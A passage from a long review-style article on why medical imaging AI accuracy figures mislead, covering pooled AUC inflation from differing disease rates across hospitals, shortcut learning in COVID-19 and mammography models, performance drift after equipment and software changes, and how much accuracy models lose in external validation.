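| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 | 0.76 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 | 0.76 |

The internal score rose as the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals grew, whichever hospital had the higher rate. The confidence intervals for the balanced cohort (0.707–0.772) and the most skewed one (0.885–0.914) are far apart, so chance is not a realistic explanation.

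The evidence that skewed training also harms a network is weaker. All four skewed cohorts gave lower scores in Indiana than the balanced one, which suggests real harm. But Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the intervals are wide and overlap, at 0.645–0.819 for the balanced cohort and 0.552–0.730 for the most skewed. The close match between 0.739 and 0.732 is also weak reassurance, because the data are compatible with a true Indiana AUC of 0.65.

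The cohorts differed in their kinds of pneumonia case as well as in their disease rates. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9%, about 990 of the 1,000 pneumonia cases came from there, and its labelling program counted a case as positive even if the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. This might be why the networks trained on the two cohorts with most of their cases from Mount Sinai did worst in Indiana, where curators had labelled the reports by hand.

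### Mammograms from Missouri and Britain

The same inflation occurs in mammography without anyone engineering it. In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) trained a model on digital mammograms from Washington University in St. Louis and from OPTIMAM, the British archive. In the screening test sets, 102 of 11,593 American examinations showed cancer (0.9%), compared with 590 of 1,880 British ones (31.4%), because OPTIMAM is enriched with cancers. The formula gives an AUC of 0.876 for a classifier that uses only the country.

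The researchers then trained a second model on equal numbers of cancers from the two sources, and equal numbers of non-cancers. For a third model, they also removed diagnostic examinations, which women have after a symptom or a suspicious screening result.

| Training images | American test | British test | Pooled test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.838 | 0.892 | 0.945 |
| Balanced between sources | 0.861 | 0.918 | 0.920 |
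| Balanced, screening only | 0.882 | 0.919 | 0.905 |

From one model to the next, the AUC rose in both countries and the pooled AUC fell. A developer who used the pooled AUC to choose between them would have picked the model with the lowest score in each country. (The improvement on American images could be chance, since the intervals overlap.)

This comparison is better controlled in one respect than the one between pneumonia cohorts, because all three models were tested on the same images. In the pneumonia cohorts, the test patients changed along with the training patients. Tsue and colleagues also split the pooled test images into two sets. One combined British cancers with American non-cancers, so a model that associated British images with cancer would score higher. The other combined American cancers with British non-cancers, so the same bias would lower the score. The first model's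 AUC was 0.367 higher on the set where the bias helped, and its other scores imply AUCs of about 0.98 and 0.61 on the two sets. Balancing the training images reduced the difference to 0.092.

The AUC can also be inflated within one hospital. In St. Louis, 10.2% of diagnostic examinations showed cancer, compared with 0.9% of screening examinations. The balanced model had an AUC of 0.861 on screening examinations and 0.862 on diagnostic ones, but 0.903 on the two together. In another test, the researchers removed the breast from every image, leaving only the markers that staff had added to show the side and angle. A model trained on these images had an AUC of 0.691 in St. Louis, where images without markers were about twice as likely to show cancer as those with markers.

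Tsue and colleagues use the term "AUC paradox" for a pooled AUC that is higher than the AUC of every separate data set. They reproduced it with simulated scores from two data sets, each with an AUC of 0.7. When one had far more positive cases and the model gave all of its cases higher scores, the pooled AUC was 0.85. Pooling reduces the AUC if the model gives lower scores to the data set with more disease. The study had no test images from a third hospital, so it measures inflation but not how the models would perform elsewhere. The company Whiterabbit AI funded the study.

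### COVID-19 detectors with separate sources for sick and healthy

Early COVID-19 studies took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, a more extreme split than in any of these pools. In the formula, p is then 1 and n is 0, so a classifier that only identifies the source reaches an AUC of 1. DeGrave and colleagues built such a dataset from 408 positive images, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers, and the 112,120 images in ChestX-ray14.

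They expected fewer shortcuts in a second set because its positive and negative images all came from the Valencia region of Spain, the positives from several hospitals and the negatives from PadChest. Networks trained on this set also did very well on its own test images and badly on the first set. Drawing both groups from the same region was not enough to prevent shortcuts, perhaps because PadChest came from a single hospital and predates the pandemic.

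Simpler networks lost as much external performance as complex ones, so the loss did not come from having too many weights, the cause that some earlier work would have suggested.

Irrelevant features could greatly change the networks' predictions. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left and right markers between one pair of images, the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. In another image, they moved the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to be in the source of the COVID-positive images, and the odds rose by a factor of about 700. These are single examples, so they don't show how often predictions changed this much.

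The networks probably also learned some real signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained a different kind of network to turn negative images into convincing positive ones. It made the lungs hazier, as COVID-19 does, but it also changed the markers, the written annotations and the brightness of the borders. The detectors kept half of their performance on outside images, but some of that half may have come from shortcuts such as the patient's position. The researchers therefore conclude that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from real signs.

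Balancing the disease rates, as in the pneumonia and mammography experiments, is impossible in a set like this because neither source contains both sick and healthy patients. The way curators assemble a set may matter more than the disease. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested four real COVID-19 collections for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found them in COVIDx, which computer scientists had released, but not in the other three, which medical professionals had curated. The test would not have found other shortcuts, such as markers.

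### Adding outside cancers to a screening archive

The Newfoundland screening archive has only 149 suspicious examinations, so in July 2026 Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues added positive cases from CMMD (Chinese digital mammograms) and CBIS-DDSM (American scanned film) to its training images. All the negative cases came from Newfoundland. The classifier was a linear probe on a network pretrained on mammograms.

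They tested each version on the same held-out Newfoundland images. They also made mixed test sets, which kept the Newfoundland negatives but added positive cases from the outside archives. The table gives sensitivity and specificity for the Newfoundland test, at a threshold set for the first model.

| Positive cases added | AUC, Newfoundland test | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC, mixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
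| None | 0.737 | 66% | 66% | – |
| CMMD | 0.644 | 55% | 63% | 0.653 |
| CBIS-DDSM | 0.640 | 55% | 66% | 0.651 |
| Both | 0.620 | 53% | 66% | 0.648 |

All three falls on the Newfoundland test were statistically significant, but the calculation treated the four images from each examination as independent, which overstates the certainty of the results. The test set also had only about 30 suspicious examinations.

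The researchers' explanation is that the classifier learned to detect an image's source instead of disease. This seems reasonable because every outside image in the training set was positive, as in the COVID-19 sets, and the same frozen features identified the source almost perfectly (AUC 0.9998).

But a classifier that relied on the source should have done extremely well on the mixed test sets, because it would rank almost every outside positive above almost every Newfoundland negative. If outside cases made up half of the positives in the CMMD test, the AUC should have been about ½ × 1.00 + ½ × 0.644, or 0.82. The outside share was probably much larger than half, since CMMD has 1,775 patients, and a larger share would raise the expected score. The actual AUC was 0.653. The low mixed scores are therefore evidence against the view of Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues, who present them as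 further support for it.

The specificity figures also don't fit this explanation well. If the classifier had treated "looks like Newfoundland" as a sign of health, it would have lowered the scores of both healthy and suspicious Newfoundland images. Sensitivity would have fallen, as it did, but specificity should have risen well above 66%, and instead it stayed the same or fell slightly.

Another possible cause is how the researchers built each training batch. Every batch of 80 images had 20 positives. With no outside cases, all 20 came from Newfoundland. After the researchers added CMMD, only about three would have come from Newfoundland if the program drew evenly from all the positive images. The classifier would then have trained mostly on lesions obvious enough for a biopsy, and on few faint findings like those in the test. The two outside archives also include biopsy-proven benign lesions,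 so "positive" covers a different mix of cases there.

Neither cause explains why the classifier did so badly on outside cases like those it had trained on, even though the features easily separated the archives. Training may have stopped too early, or the selected version of the classifier may have happened to suit one kind of image. Retraining with several random seeds and reporting separate scores for the outside positives would help settle the question. For now, the study is fair evidence that adding outside cancer cases can make a screening model worse, but not that a shortcut was responsible.

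### Foundation models trained on pooled archives

A pooled score can hide weaknesses in foundation models too. For *Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models across Datasets in Breast Mammography*, Germani, Selin-Türk and colleagues (2025) collected ten mammography datasets from countries including Egypt, Iraq, Lebanon and Vietnam. They trained linear classifiers on frozen features from five pretrained networks to label images as healthy, benign or malignant. Classifiers using Mammo-CLIP, the best of the five networks, had an average F1 score of 0.73 when tested on the dataset they were trained on and 0.32 on the others. A single classifier trained on all the datasets averaged 0.65.

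The pooled classifier had trained on images from every set in the test, so its score of 0.65 is an internal one. Germani and colleagues compare it with 0.37, the average for the classifiers trained on one set, and conclude that pooling improves generalisation. The fairer comparison is with 0.73, which shows no gain from pooling. To test whether the pooled classifier generalised better, they would have had to hold out entire sets, as Cohen and colleagues did with chest X-rays.

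An image's source was also a strong clue to its diagnosis. After the researchers selected images, the Chinese set had no healthy cases, the Iraqi set had no benign ones, and the Lebanese set had 1,993 benign images and only two malignant ones. Mammo-CLIP's features formed tight clusters by data set. A classifier could therefore have ruled out a diagnosis just by recognising where an image came from, although Germani and colleagues did not test whether theirs did. The missing categories also help to explain the very low external scores, because a classifier trained on almost no malignant images can hardly recognise them elsewhere.

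In 2026, Germani's group published a paper in *Medical Image Analysis* on how aggregating data from many institutions can mask shortcut-like behaviour. According to Luu and Tuchinov, it again used frozen networks and ten mammography sets, and found that the errors, confidence and calibration of classifiers trained on the pooled data varied with the source. An average across the pool conceals this variation. Differences between sources do not prove that a classifier used a shortcut, since some archives have harder images or poorer labels. This is presumably why the paper calls the behaviour "shortcut-like".

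### How much inflation to expect in ordinary pools

The engineered pneumonia cohorts show that a difference in disease rates between two hospitals can inflate an internal score if a model can tell the hospitals apart, even when the overall disease rate stays the same. The score was 0.16 higher in the most skewed cohort than in the balanced one, but inflation may not usually be that large. In the most skewed cohort, pneumonia was 99 times as common at one hospital as at the other, and few naturally pooled datasets are so uneven. The original mixture of Mount Sinai and NIH images, with a ratio of almost 30, comes closer than most.

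The disease rates in CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 give a better idea of what to expect. The table shows how well the name of the archive alone would predict each finding if a researcher pooled equal numbers of images from the two. The last column is for a network that has an AUC of 0.85 within each archive and adjusts its scores perfectly for each archive's disease rate. This column uses the same bell-curve assumption that reproduced the 0.931 for pneumonia.

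| Finding | Rate in CheXpert | Rate in ChestX-ray14 | AUC from archive alone | Network's pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oedema | 23.8% | 2.1% | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Pleural effusion | 40.0% | 11.9% | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Cardiomegaly | 11.9% | 2.5% | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Atelectasis | 15.2% | 10.3% | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Consolidation | 6.1% | 4.2% | 0.55 | 0.85 |

On these assumptions, pooling would add about 0.06 to the AUC for oedema, 0.03 for effusion and cardiomegaly, and almost nothing for the other two. The gain for oedema is as large as many of the losses researchers have reported when moving a network to another hospital. A network could therefore appear to have lost accuracy at a new hospital when it had lost only the benefit of pooling.

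In natural data, the extra score may not all come from a shortcut. Patients at the hospital with more disease are often more seriously ill, so their disease may be easier to see. Some pairs of patients from different hospitals would then be easy to rank from the lungs alone. The same explanation is possible in the engineered cohorts, because shifting the cases towards one hospital also changes how severe they are. Testing the network separately at each hospital removes the contribution of cross-hospital pairs, whatever its cause.

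That check works only for groups that someone has recorded. Zech and colleagues discovered the reversed colours in the emergency department's images after their network had separated the departments perfectly. Tsue and colleagues could separate screening from diagnostic examinations because the archive labelled them. A single-hospital archive without such labels may also contain wards, machines or clinics with very different disease rates, and its internal score would then be inflated in the same way.

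## What changes when images come from different years

Images in an archive can form hidden groups by year, just as they can by ward or machine. Few researchers have measured the effect of year directly by training a network on a hospital's earlier images and testing it on later ones from the same hospital. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, reviewed the 23 papers from a 2022 conference on machine learning in health care and found none that took time into account. One likely reason is that many archives have no usable dates. Without them, researchers split the images at random, so every year supplies both training and test images.

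### A direct test on MIMIC-CXR

Zhou and colleagues designed a test that copies what a hospital could have done. For each year, they train a model on images up to that year, then test it on held-out images from the same year and on all images from each later year. They compare models trained on all earlier years with models trained on only the latest four.

They trained DenseNet-121 networks only on MIMIC-CXR, to detect its 14 labels. They estimated each image's year as the midpoint of a three-year window. These estimates are rough, as they run from 2010 to 2018 but the archive covers only 2011 to 2016.

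With a random split, the network had an average AUC of 0.860. Across all the study's data sets, which were mostly tables of patient records, models trained and tested on random splits usually scored higher than any model trained only on earlier years. Random splits therefore tend to overstate how well a model will do on future patients. On MIMIC-CXR, however, AUC stayed fairly stable as the gap between training and test years grew.

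When the test images came from later years, networks trained on the full history did better than those trained on only the latest four years. This advantage largely disappeared when the researchers cut the full history down to as many images as the four-year set. The gain therefore came mostly from having more images, and the age of the older ones did little harm. This also suggests that models score higher on random splits partly because those splits leave more images for training than a cutoff at an early year does.

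The test could have missed some changes. Three-year windows smooth out a sudden drop, and the average is weighted toward the most common labels, so a rarer disease could have become harder to detect without changing the average much.

### What a calendar year contains

Machines, software, patients and labels can all change from year to year, and they often change together. The switch from film to digital mammography is the most obvious example, but digital images also vary widely.

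*A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) covers 498 digital mammography machines in use in Britain between January 2023 and February 2024. The audit included seven models, and each model ran between two and seven versions of the manufacturer's software. The five screening units with Fujifilm machines all processed their images differently. On Siemens machines, the X-ray dose, which affects how grainy an image looks, ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard setting.

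The researchers also had records of 26 Hologic machines from 2011 to 2024, with between two and six software versions in use at any one time. One version had been in use for ten years and was still running in 2024, while others went out of use within a year or two. Two mammograms from 2024 could therefore differ more in their processing than one from 2024 and one from 2015.

The year an image was taken is a poor substitute for a record of the equipment, but the two are related. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes a collection of about 40,000 British mammography examinations, 46% of which came from a single combination of software versions on an older Hologic model. It notes that software versions may correlate with date because hospitals update their machines systematically.

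The reliability of a label also depends on the age of the image. Researchers can label a mammogram healthy only after the woman has stayed free of cancer for some time, so recent images either have less reliable labels or must be left out. A training set with good labels is therefore already a few years old when developers start using it.

### Cancers and healthy women from different years

Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, deliberately built test sets in which the cancers came from different years than the healthy examinations. Their collection of screening mammograms, taken in three Swedish regions between January 2008 and April 2019, had 7,790 examinations of women diagnosed with cancer within three years and 38,509 of healthy women. Three commercial systems, from Lunit, Vara and Therapixel,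 scored every examination.

When the cancers came from early years and the healthy examinations from late ones, all three systems had a significantly higher AUC than on the full collection. With late cancers and early healthy examinations, all three had a significantly lower one. (The paper gives the periods as 2008–2010 and 2017–2019 in its results, but as 2008–2012 and 2015–2019 in its methods and tables.)

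Both results could arise even if the systems' ability to find cancer had not changed. Suppose a system's scores for women with cancer and for healthy women follow bell curves of equal width, and its AUC is 0.90 in both periods. If newer machines lower every score by half a standard deviation, comparing cancers from the earlier period with healthy women from the later period gives an AUC of 0.95, and the reverse comparison gives 0.82. The Swedish results have the same pattern, although later cancers that were harder to see would also produce it.

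For each mismatched sample, the researchers then found the threshold at which each system detected as many cancers as two radiologists reading the mammograms. They applied that threshold to a representative sample and compared the results with those from a correctly chosen threshold. The table gives the range across the three systems.

| Sample used to set the threshold | Change in cancer detection rate | Change in false positive rate |
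|---|---|---|
| Early cancers, late healthy women | −3% to +1% | −13% to +6% |
| Late cancers, early healthy women | +17% to +19% | +87% to +130% |
| Cancers in women over 55, healthy women of 55 or under | 0% to +4% | 0% to +19% |
| Cancers in women of 55 or under, healthy women over 55 | +16% to +27% | +95% to +160% |
| Low breast density only | +1% to +7% | +4% to +36% |
| High breast density only | +8% to +16% | +44% to +80% |
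| Invasive cancers only | +8% to +9% | +38% to +42% |
| GE cancers, Philips healthy women | +12% to +20% | +59% to +137% |
| Philips cancers, GE healthy women | −18% to −4% | −60% to −8% |
| Philips only, then used on GE | −33% to −13% | −78% to −39% |
| GE only, then used on Philips | +11% to +33% | +63% to +442% |

With a threshold set on cancers from the later years and healthy women from the earlier years, a system would thus find more cancers but raise roughly twice as many false alarms. The healthy women's scores do not affect how many cancers a system finds, so under this method the threshold should depend only on the cancers in the sample. Matching the radiologists on the later cancers required a lower threshold, either because the systems gave those cancers lower scores or because the radiologists caught more of them.

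Schurz and colleagues attribute the effect of examination year mainly to equipment models and software versions, because the mix of both differed between the early and late examinations. This is plausible, but they did not hold the equipment constant and vary only the year, so they could not rule out changes in the cancers or in the radiologists' habits.

The manufacturer had the largest effect in the study. An increase of 442% would raise a false positive rate from 5% to 27%. All three systems performed better on Philips images than on GE images, whereas the model in the Swiss programme did worst on Philips images. Philips images are evidently not difficult for every system, so a hospital cannot judge a machine by how well another company's model performs on its images. In Sweden, the Philips images came from one region and the GE images from the other two. The women in the three regions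 were similar, but the systems' performance differed even between the two GE regions.

The collection meant to be representative also had an imbalance between manufacturers. Philips machines supplied 35% of its cancer examinations but only 20% of its healthy ones, compared with 43% and 48% in a complete set of examinations from 2017. In the researchers' experiment, pairing Philips examinations of women with cancer with GE examinations of healthy women inflated the AUC, so the AUCs for the full collection may also be somewhat too high.

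The systems did better on older women and on less dense breasts, which helps explain why a mismatch in age had such large effects. The density results are harder to accept, because a threshold set on all women should lie between one set on women with low density and one set on women with high density. Instead, both of the density-specific thresholds raised cancer detection and false positives in all three systems compared with the threshold set on all women. The paper does not explain this, so some of the smaller changes in the table may come from the calculation rather than the mismatch.

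The length of follow-up changed the comparison with radiologists. At a specificity of 93%, the radiologists' sensitivity was 93% for cancers diagnosed within 12 months, 73% within 24, 54% within 36 and 33% within 48. A short follow-up favours the radiologists because it mostly counts cancers they had already found. All three systems matched the radiologists at 36 months but fell behind them at 12 and 24. A system could therefore look worse beside radiologists on a newer test set with shorter follow-up than on an older one, even if neither the system nor the radiologists had changed.

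### New software on the same machines

A commercial AI system flagged many more women for recall after a Scottish breast screening service upgraded the software on its mammography machines. Researchers ran the system on about 56,000 mammograms from 2016 to 2019, all taken on machines of the same make and model. The service upgraded four machines at different times, and the system's recall rate jumped at each machine's upgrade date. At a fixed threshold, it flagged 8–13% of women each month before the upgrades and 24–39% afterwards. The first human reader's recall rate hardly changed.

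This is convincing because the machines were upgraded on different dates, and a change in the women attending, or in how doctors diagnosed cancer, would not have coincided with each upgrade. According to Mackenzie and colleagues, the upgrade changed the sharpness of the images in a way that was barely visible. They identify the upgrade as version 1.10.0.412, but the version recorded in the image files changed from 1.7 to 1.8, so the manufacturer's notes on 1.10 may not describe the change responsible.

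The Scottish researchers needed a separate threshold for each software version. These thresholds lowered the model's recall rate to 13%, still more than twice the first reader's 5.4%, but the model also found more of the cancers detected at screening (91% against 86%).

Kelly and colleagues also suspected that newer machines were partly why Google's system recalled too many women in London. Their older images already showed such an effect. The system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model, compared with 6.3% on the older Hologic model that supplied most of the data. The women on the two machines were not matched, but the difference appeared without the eight-year gap between these images and the trial.

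Resetting the threshold helped one service more than the other. The aim was to keep the system's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's, and after the reset the gap was 2.0 points at one service and 5.3 at the other. The trial's AUC matched the older one and was based on 73 cancers, all found at that round of screening. Kelly and colleagues recalculated the older results with the trial's short follow-up before comparing them, so a change in how they counted cancers does not explain the stable AUC.

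A software upgrade can also improve a model's accuracy. In *The impact of updated imaging software* (2025), Cai, Golatta and colleagues studied an ultrasound method that measures the stiffness of a breast lump by how fast a vibration travels through it. They trained several models on the original software's measurements of 1,288 women, then tested them on 385 other patients measured with both the original and new versions. Both tests used the same patients, at the same age and with the same lumps, so the comparison isolates the effect of the software better than a comparison between years could.

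| Model | AUC, original software | AUC, new software |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.902 | 0.941 |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 0.872 | 0.934 |
| MARS (a curve built from straight segments) | 0.894 | 0.847 |

The manufacturer had extended the range of speeds the software could record, to separate benign from malignant lumps more clearly. The average first reading rose from 2.95 to 4.80 metres per second. Two models benefited from the clearer separation even though they had not been trained on the new measurements. The third got worse, possibly because a curve fitted to the old range predicted poorly at higher speeds, but the researchers did not test this.

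These models used a few numbers per patient, such as age and stiffness, not the ultrasound images. The results show that the same upgrade can help one model and harm another, but not how much an upgrade would affect a deep network that reads images.

### COVID-19 as a sudden break

Within a few weeks, COVID-19 changed which patients had chest X-rays, while most hospitals kept the same machines. Researchers therefore had a rare chance to study the effect of a large change in the patient population at a known date.

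Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, used all 90,581 chest X-ray examinations at Massachusetts General Hospital from July 2019 to June 2021. They trained a DenseNet-121 on the first three months and used the next three to establish its normal performance. They then combined changes in the images, the accompanying records and the network's outputs into one measure of drift, meaning how far recent data had moved from that normal period.

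The measure rose sharply in mid-March 2020 and never returned to its earlier level. The network's AUC for cardiomegaly fell and stayed low, while its AUC for lung opacity improved from May 2020. The table gives the share of 30-day periods in which AUC stayed within three standard deviations of its normal average.

| Finding | Low drift | High drift |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 71% | 5% |
| Lung opacity | 83% | 10% |
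| Atelectasis | 91% | 39% |
| Pneumonia | 91% | 51% |
| Oedema | 85% | 81% |
| Pleural effusion | 100% | 89% |
| Pneumothorax | 100% | 100% |

A low percentage means that AUC had changed, but it could have risen or fallen. The normal range was probably too narrow, because three months contain only about three separate 30-day periods. The AUC for cardiomegaly was outside its range in 29% of periods even when drift was low. The AUC for pneumothorax stayed within its range partly because it had fluctuated so much before the pandemic.

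Sicker patients could explain the fall for cardiomegaly, since they are more often imaged with portable X-rays, which make the heart look wider. Merkow and colleagues did not test this explanation. The labels might also have contributed. A language model extracted them from radiologists' reports, and the pandemic could have changed what radiologists mentioned.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, found a much smaller change in performance at three hospital sites near Toronto. They followed a classifier for 14 findings across 239,235 X-rays from before and after the start of the pandemic. Its average AUC hardly changed during the first wave, but a statistical test on the images and the classifier's outputs did detect, after a delay, that the patients had changed.

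The test first turns each X-ray into a list of numbers. Some come from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images, and the rest are the classifier's scores. It then compares old and new X-rays using a function k that measures how similar two lists are:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares old and new X-rays by how similar the images are within and between the two groups. If both groups come from the same distribution, an old image is, on average, as similar to a new one as to another old one, so the terms cancel out and the MMD is near zero. A large value means the groups differ. The calculation needs no diagnoses, so a hospital can run it long before it knows whether the classifier was right.

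To find out which changes the test could detect, Kore and colleagues deliberately altered the mix of patients. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but patients over 65 had to increase by 30%. Detection also depended on the number of images. With 4,000 images in each group, the test detected a 40% increase in men, but with 500 it detected no increase in men. A small hospital might need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays.

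The researchers conclude that monitoring accuracy alone misses drift. That is true, but the drift it missed in this case may have been harmless. The flat AUC is also evidence that a classifier can maintain its performance through a large change in patients, at least on average. But in the researchers' own experiments, scores for individual diseases changed more than the overall scores, and the Boston results would look much more stable if Merkow and colleagues had reported only the average.

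A drift alarm is a reason to check a model's accuracy on newly labelled images, but it does not prove that accuracy has fallen. Merkow and colleagues describe their measure as sensitive to changes in performance but not specific to them. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (October 2026) addresses the same problem by distinguishing shifts that a monitor can detect from those that make a model less accurate.

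### Gradual ageing or specific changes

The harm seems to come from specific changes rather than from the age of the data itself. The Scottish recall rates jumped at each upgrade, and the Boston results changed in the month the pandemic arrived. If age were the cause, accuracy should decline a little each year, but Zhou and colleagues found little sign of a decline over several years of MIMIC-CXR data.

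Their patient records also fit the second pattern. In one data set, an American cancer registry, AUC for predicting survival from lung cancer jumped around 1988, when the registry introduced new codes for how far a tumour had spread. Several models lost accuracy around 2003, when the registry withdrew those codes. Models also trained on records from before 1988 avoided the drop, perhaps because they had learned to predict survival without the codes. Discarding the oldest data would therefore have done harm in this case.

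*Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* took a network trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested it on 259,361 X-rays of outpatients, taken from 2010 to 2022 at a Veterans Health Administration hospital in Boston. About 93% of the patients were men, so the effect of the years is harder to separate from that of the hospital and its patients.

| Finding | AUC, MIMIC-CXR test images | AUC, veterans |
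|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.894 | 0.920 |
| Atelectasis | 0.762 | 0.801 |
| Pneumonia | 0.713 | 0.683 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.793 | 0.753 |
| Support devices | 0.876 | 0.793 |
| Enlarged central chest | 0.727 | 0.519 |

The average AUC across all 14 labels fell by about 0.04, which is typical of a move between hospitals. Only the last two differences in the table were statistically significant. Performance varied more by the year of the X-ray than by any other grouping the researchers tried, including age and sex.

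That could be a sign of ageing, but the study does not establish it. The researchers could compare years only among the veterans, because MIMIC-CXR's dates are altered, and variation between years need not be a steady decline. The labels alone could have caused large differences. When the researchers replaced the CheXpert labelling program with CheXbert, keeping the same network and images, the AUC for cardiomegaly on the veterans' X-rays rose from 0.753 to 0.862. If radiologists changed how they worded their reports over those 12 years, the measured accuracy could have changed too.

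Overall, the evidence suggests that models perform worse because of specific changes, not the age of the images itself. In mammography, the best-supported causes are changes in equipment and software. But researchers cannot always find the change responsible. When one group retested a COVID-19 detector on 5,893 more patients from the hospital that had supplied the detector's original images, the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The new images covered a longer period that included vaccinated patients and new variants of the virus.

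Differences in date, vaccination, severity of illness, age and sex did not fully explain the detector's drop in performance. Any drop that remained among patients from the same dates cannot have come from the passage of time. The researchers suspect that the detector had overfitted its original data. If so, the weakness was there from the start, and testing on later patients revealed it.

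## What reviews of published studies say about reported accuracy

Most of the external tests described so far come from researchers studying how models perform at a new hospital. Reviews of published studies also cover ordinary papers, in which developers present a new model and report its accuracy. These reviews can therefore show how often developers test their models externally and how much accuracy the models usually lose in those tests.

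### How often researchers test on outside images

*Radiology artificial intelligence* counted external tests in 535 deep learning studies from 2015 to 2019. Newer reviews cover narrower groups of studies. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) covers networks that identify standard views of a fetus, and *Vision Foundation Models in Radiology* (Vergara-Richart, Rafael-Palou and colleagues, 2026) covers foundation models. Two reviews from neighbouring fields cover papers on surgery from a 2023 conference (*Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, 2025) and models that combine several kinds of medical data (*Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence*, 2026).

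| Studies | Share with an external test |
|---|---|
| Deep learning in radiology, 2015–2019 | 31% |
| Fetal ultrasound | 35% |
| Radiology foundation models, to March 2026 | 34% |
| Surgery, 2023 | 20% (another 26% unclear) |
| Several kinds of data, older studies | 28% |
| Several kinds of data, newer studies | about 21% |

The definitions differ, so small differences between most of the rows mean little. The surgery figure, for example, includes tests on a different type of operation. The last two rows share a definition and do not show external testing becoming more common, although the newer figure is only an estimate.

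Of the 67 foundation model studies, 65 reported some test of generalisation, but this usually meant trying the model on a different disease. Although 56 studies had data from several centres, only 23 tested their models at a different centre and only four on a different scanner. Vergara-Richart and colleagues, who work at the imaging company Quibim, have no category for a change of period. Neha and Shukla (2026), in *Radiomics in Medical Imaging*, find that models based on measurements of a tumour's shape and texture are also rarely tested on later patients.

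Some researchers use the word "validation" for the images they use to choose the best version of a network, and others use it for a test at another hospital, so readers can mistake an internal test for an external one. *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2020) describes this inconsistency.

The shortage of external tests also affects reviews that pool accuracy figures. *Performance of MRI-based deep learning models*, a review of models that identify an aggressive type of breast cancer, gives a combined AUC of 0.85 from nine internal patient groups. Two of the studies also tested their models on external patients but did not report enough data for the reviewers to use.

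### How much accuracy models usually lose

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, searched for studies from January 2015 to April 2021 that had tested a deep learning model on outside images. They found 83 studies, covering 86 algorithms. Nearly half of the algorithms were for the chest, and only five were for the breast. The table shows how their AUCs changed, based on percentages in AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*

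| Change in AUC on outside images | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| Gain of 0.10 or more | 1 |
| Gain of 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 |
| Change of less than 0.05 | 40 |
| Loss of 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 |
| Loss of 0.10 or more | 21 |

Of the 86 algorithms, 70 (81%) lost at least a little accuracy. Since 42 lost 0.05 or more, the median loss was probably just under 0.05, which fits the range of 0.02 to 0.08 in most tests on adult chest X-rays. But a developer can't count on a typical result, because almost a quarter of the algorithms lost 0.10 or more.

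The external sets were mostly smaller than the sets used for development, so chance affected many of these results. Suppose an external set has 50 patients with a disease and 50 without it, and the model's true AUC is 0.85. The standard error is then about 0.04. Even if the model were as good as before, its measured AUC would fall by 0.05 or more in about one such test in ten and rise by that much in about one in ten. Chance alone should therefore produce similar numbers of large gains and large losses. Yu and colleagues found four gains of at least 0.05 and 42 losses, so most of the losses need another explanation.

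The reviewers found no feature of the studies associated with how much performance fell in external validation. According to Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, the features examined included the size of the development set and the number of institutions that supplied it. This is only weak evidence that more varied training data does not help, because the 86 algorithms dealt with very different diseases and types of scan, and those differences could easily hide a real benefit.

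Other reviews report similar averages. In *Radiology artificial intelligence*, performance fell by an average of 6% in the 77 studies that allowed a comparison, and results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. In the fetal ultrasound review, the median loss in accuracy was 0.064, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.031 and 0.118.

Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, report a smaller median loss in AUC, about 0.03, but only four of the six studies they reviewed gave an AUC for both tests. They also conclude that specificity falls more than sensitivity, though their table does not support this as a general pattern. Of the four models with specificity figures for both tests, two had higher specificity on outside patients, one lost one percentage point, and one fell from 94% to 70%. The table also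 describes a model that detects prostate cancer on scans of the nasopharynx, the top of the throat, so at least one entry is wrong.

These averages don't show how much of the loss comes from an inflated internal score and how much from a real decline at the new site. Because the patients may also differ, *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) measures performance separately on outside patients who resemble those in the development data. Ordinary external tests showed a gap at four hospitals, and the matched comparison changed how the researchers interpreted it. Reviewers can rarely make this comparison with published studies, because they have only summary figures for each hospital.

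### What went wrong in COVID-19 imaging

*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviewed models that detect COVID-19 or predict its course from chest X-rays or CT scans.

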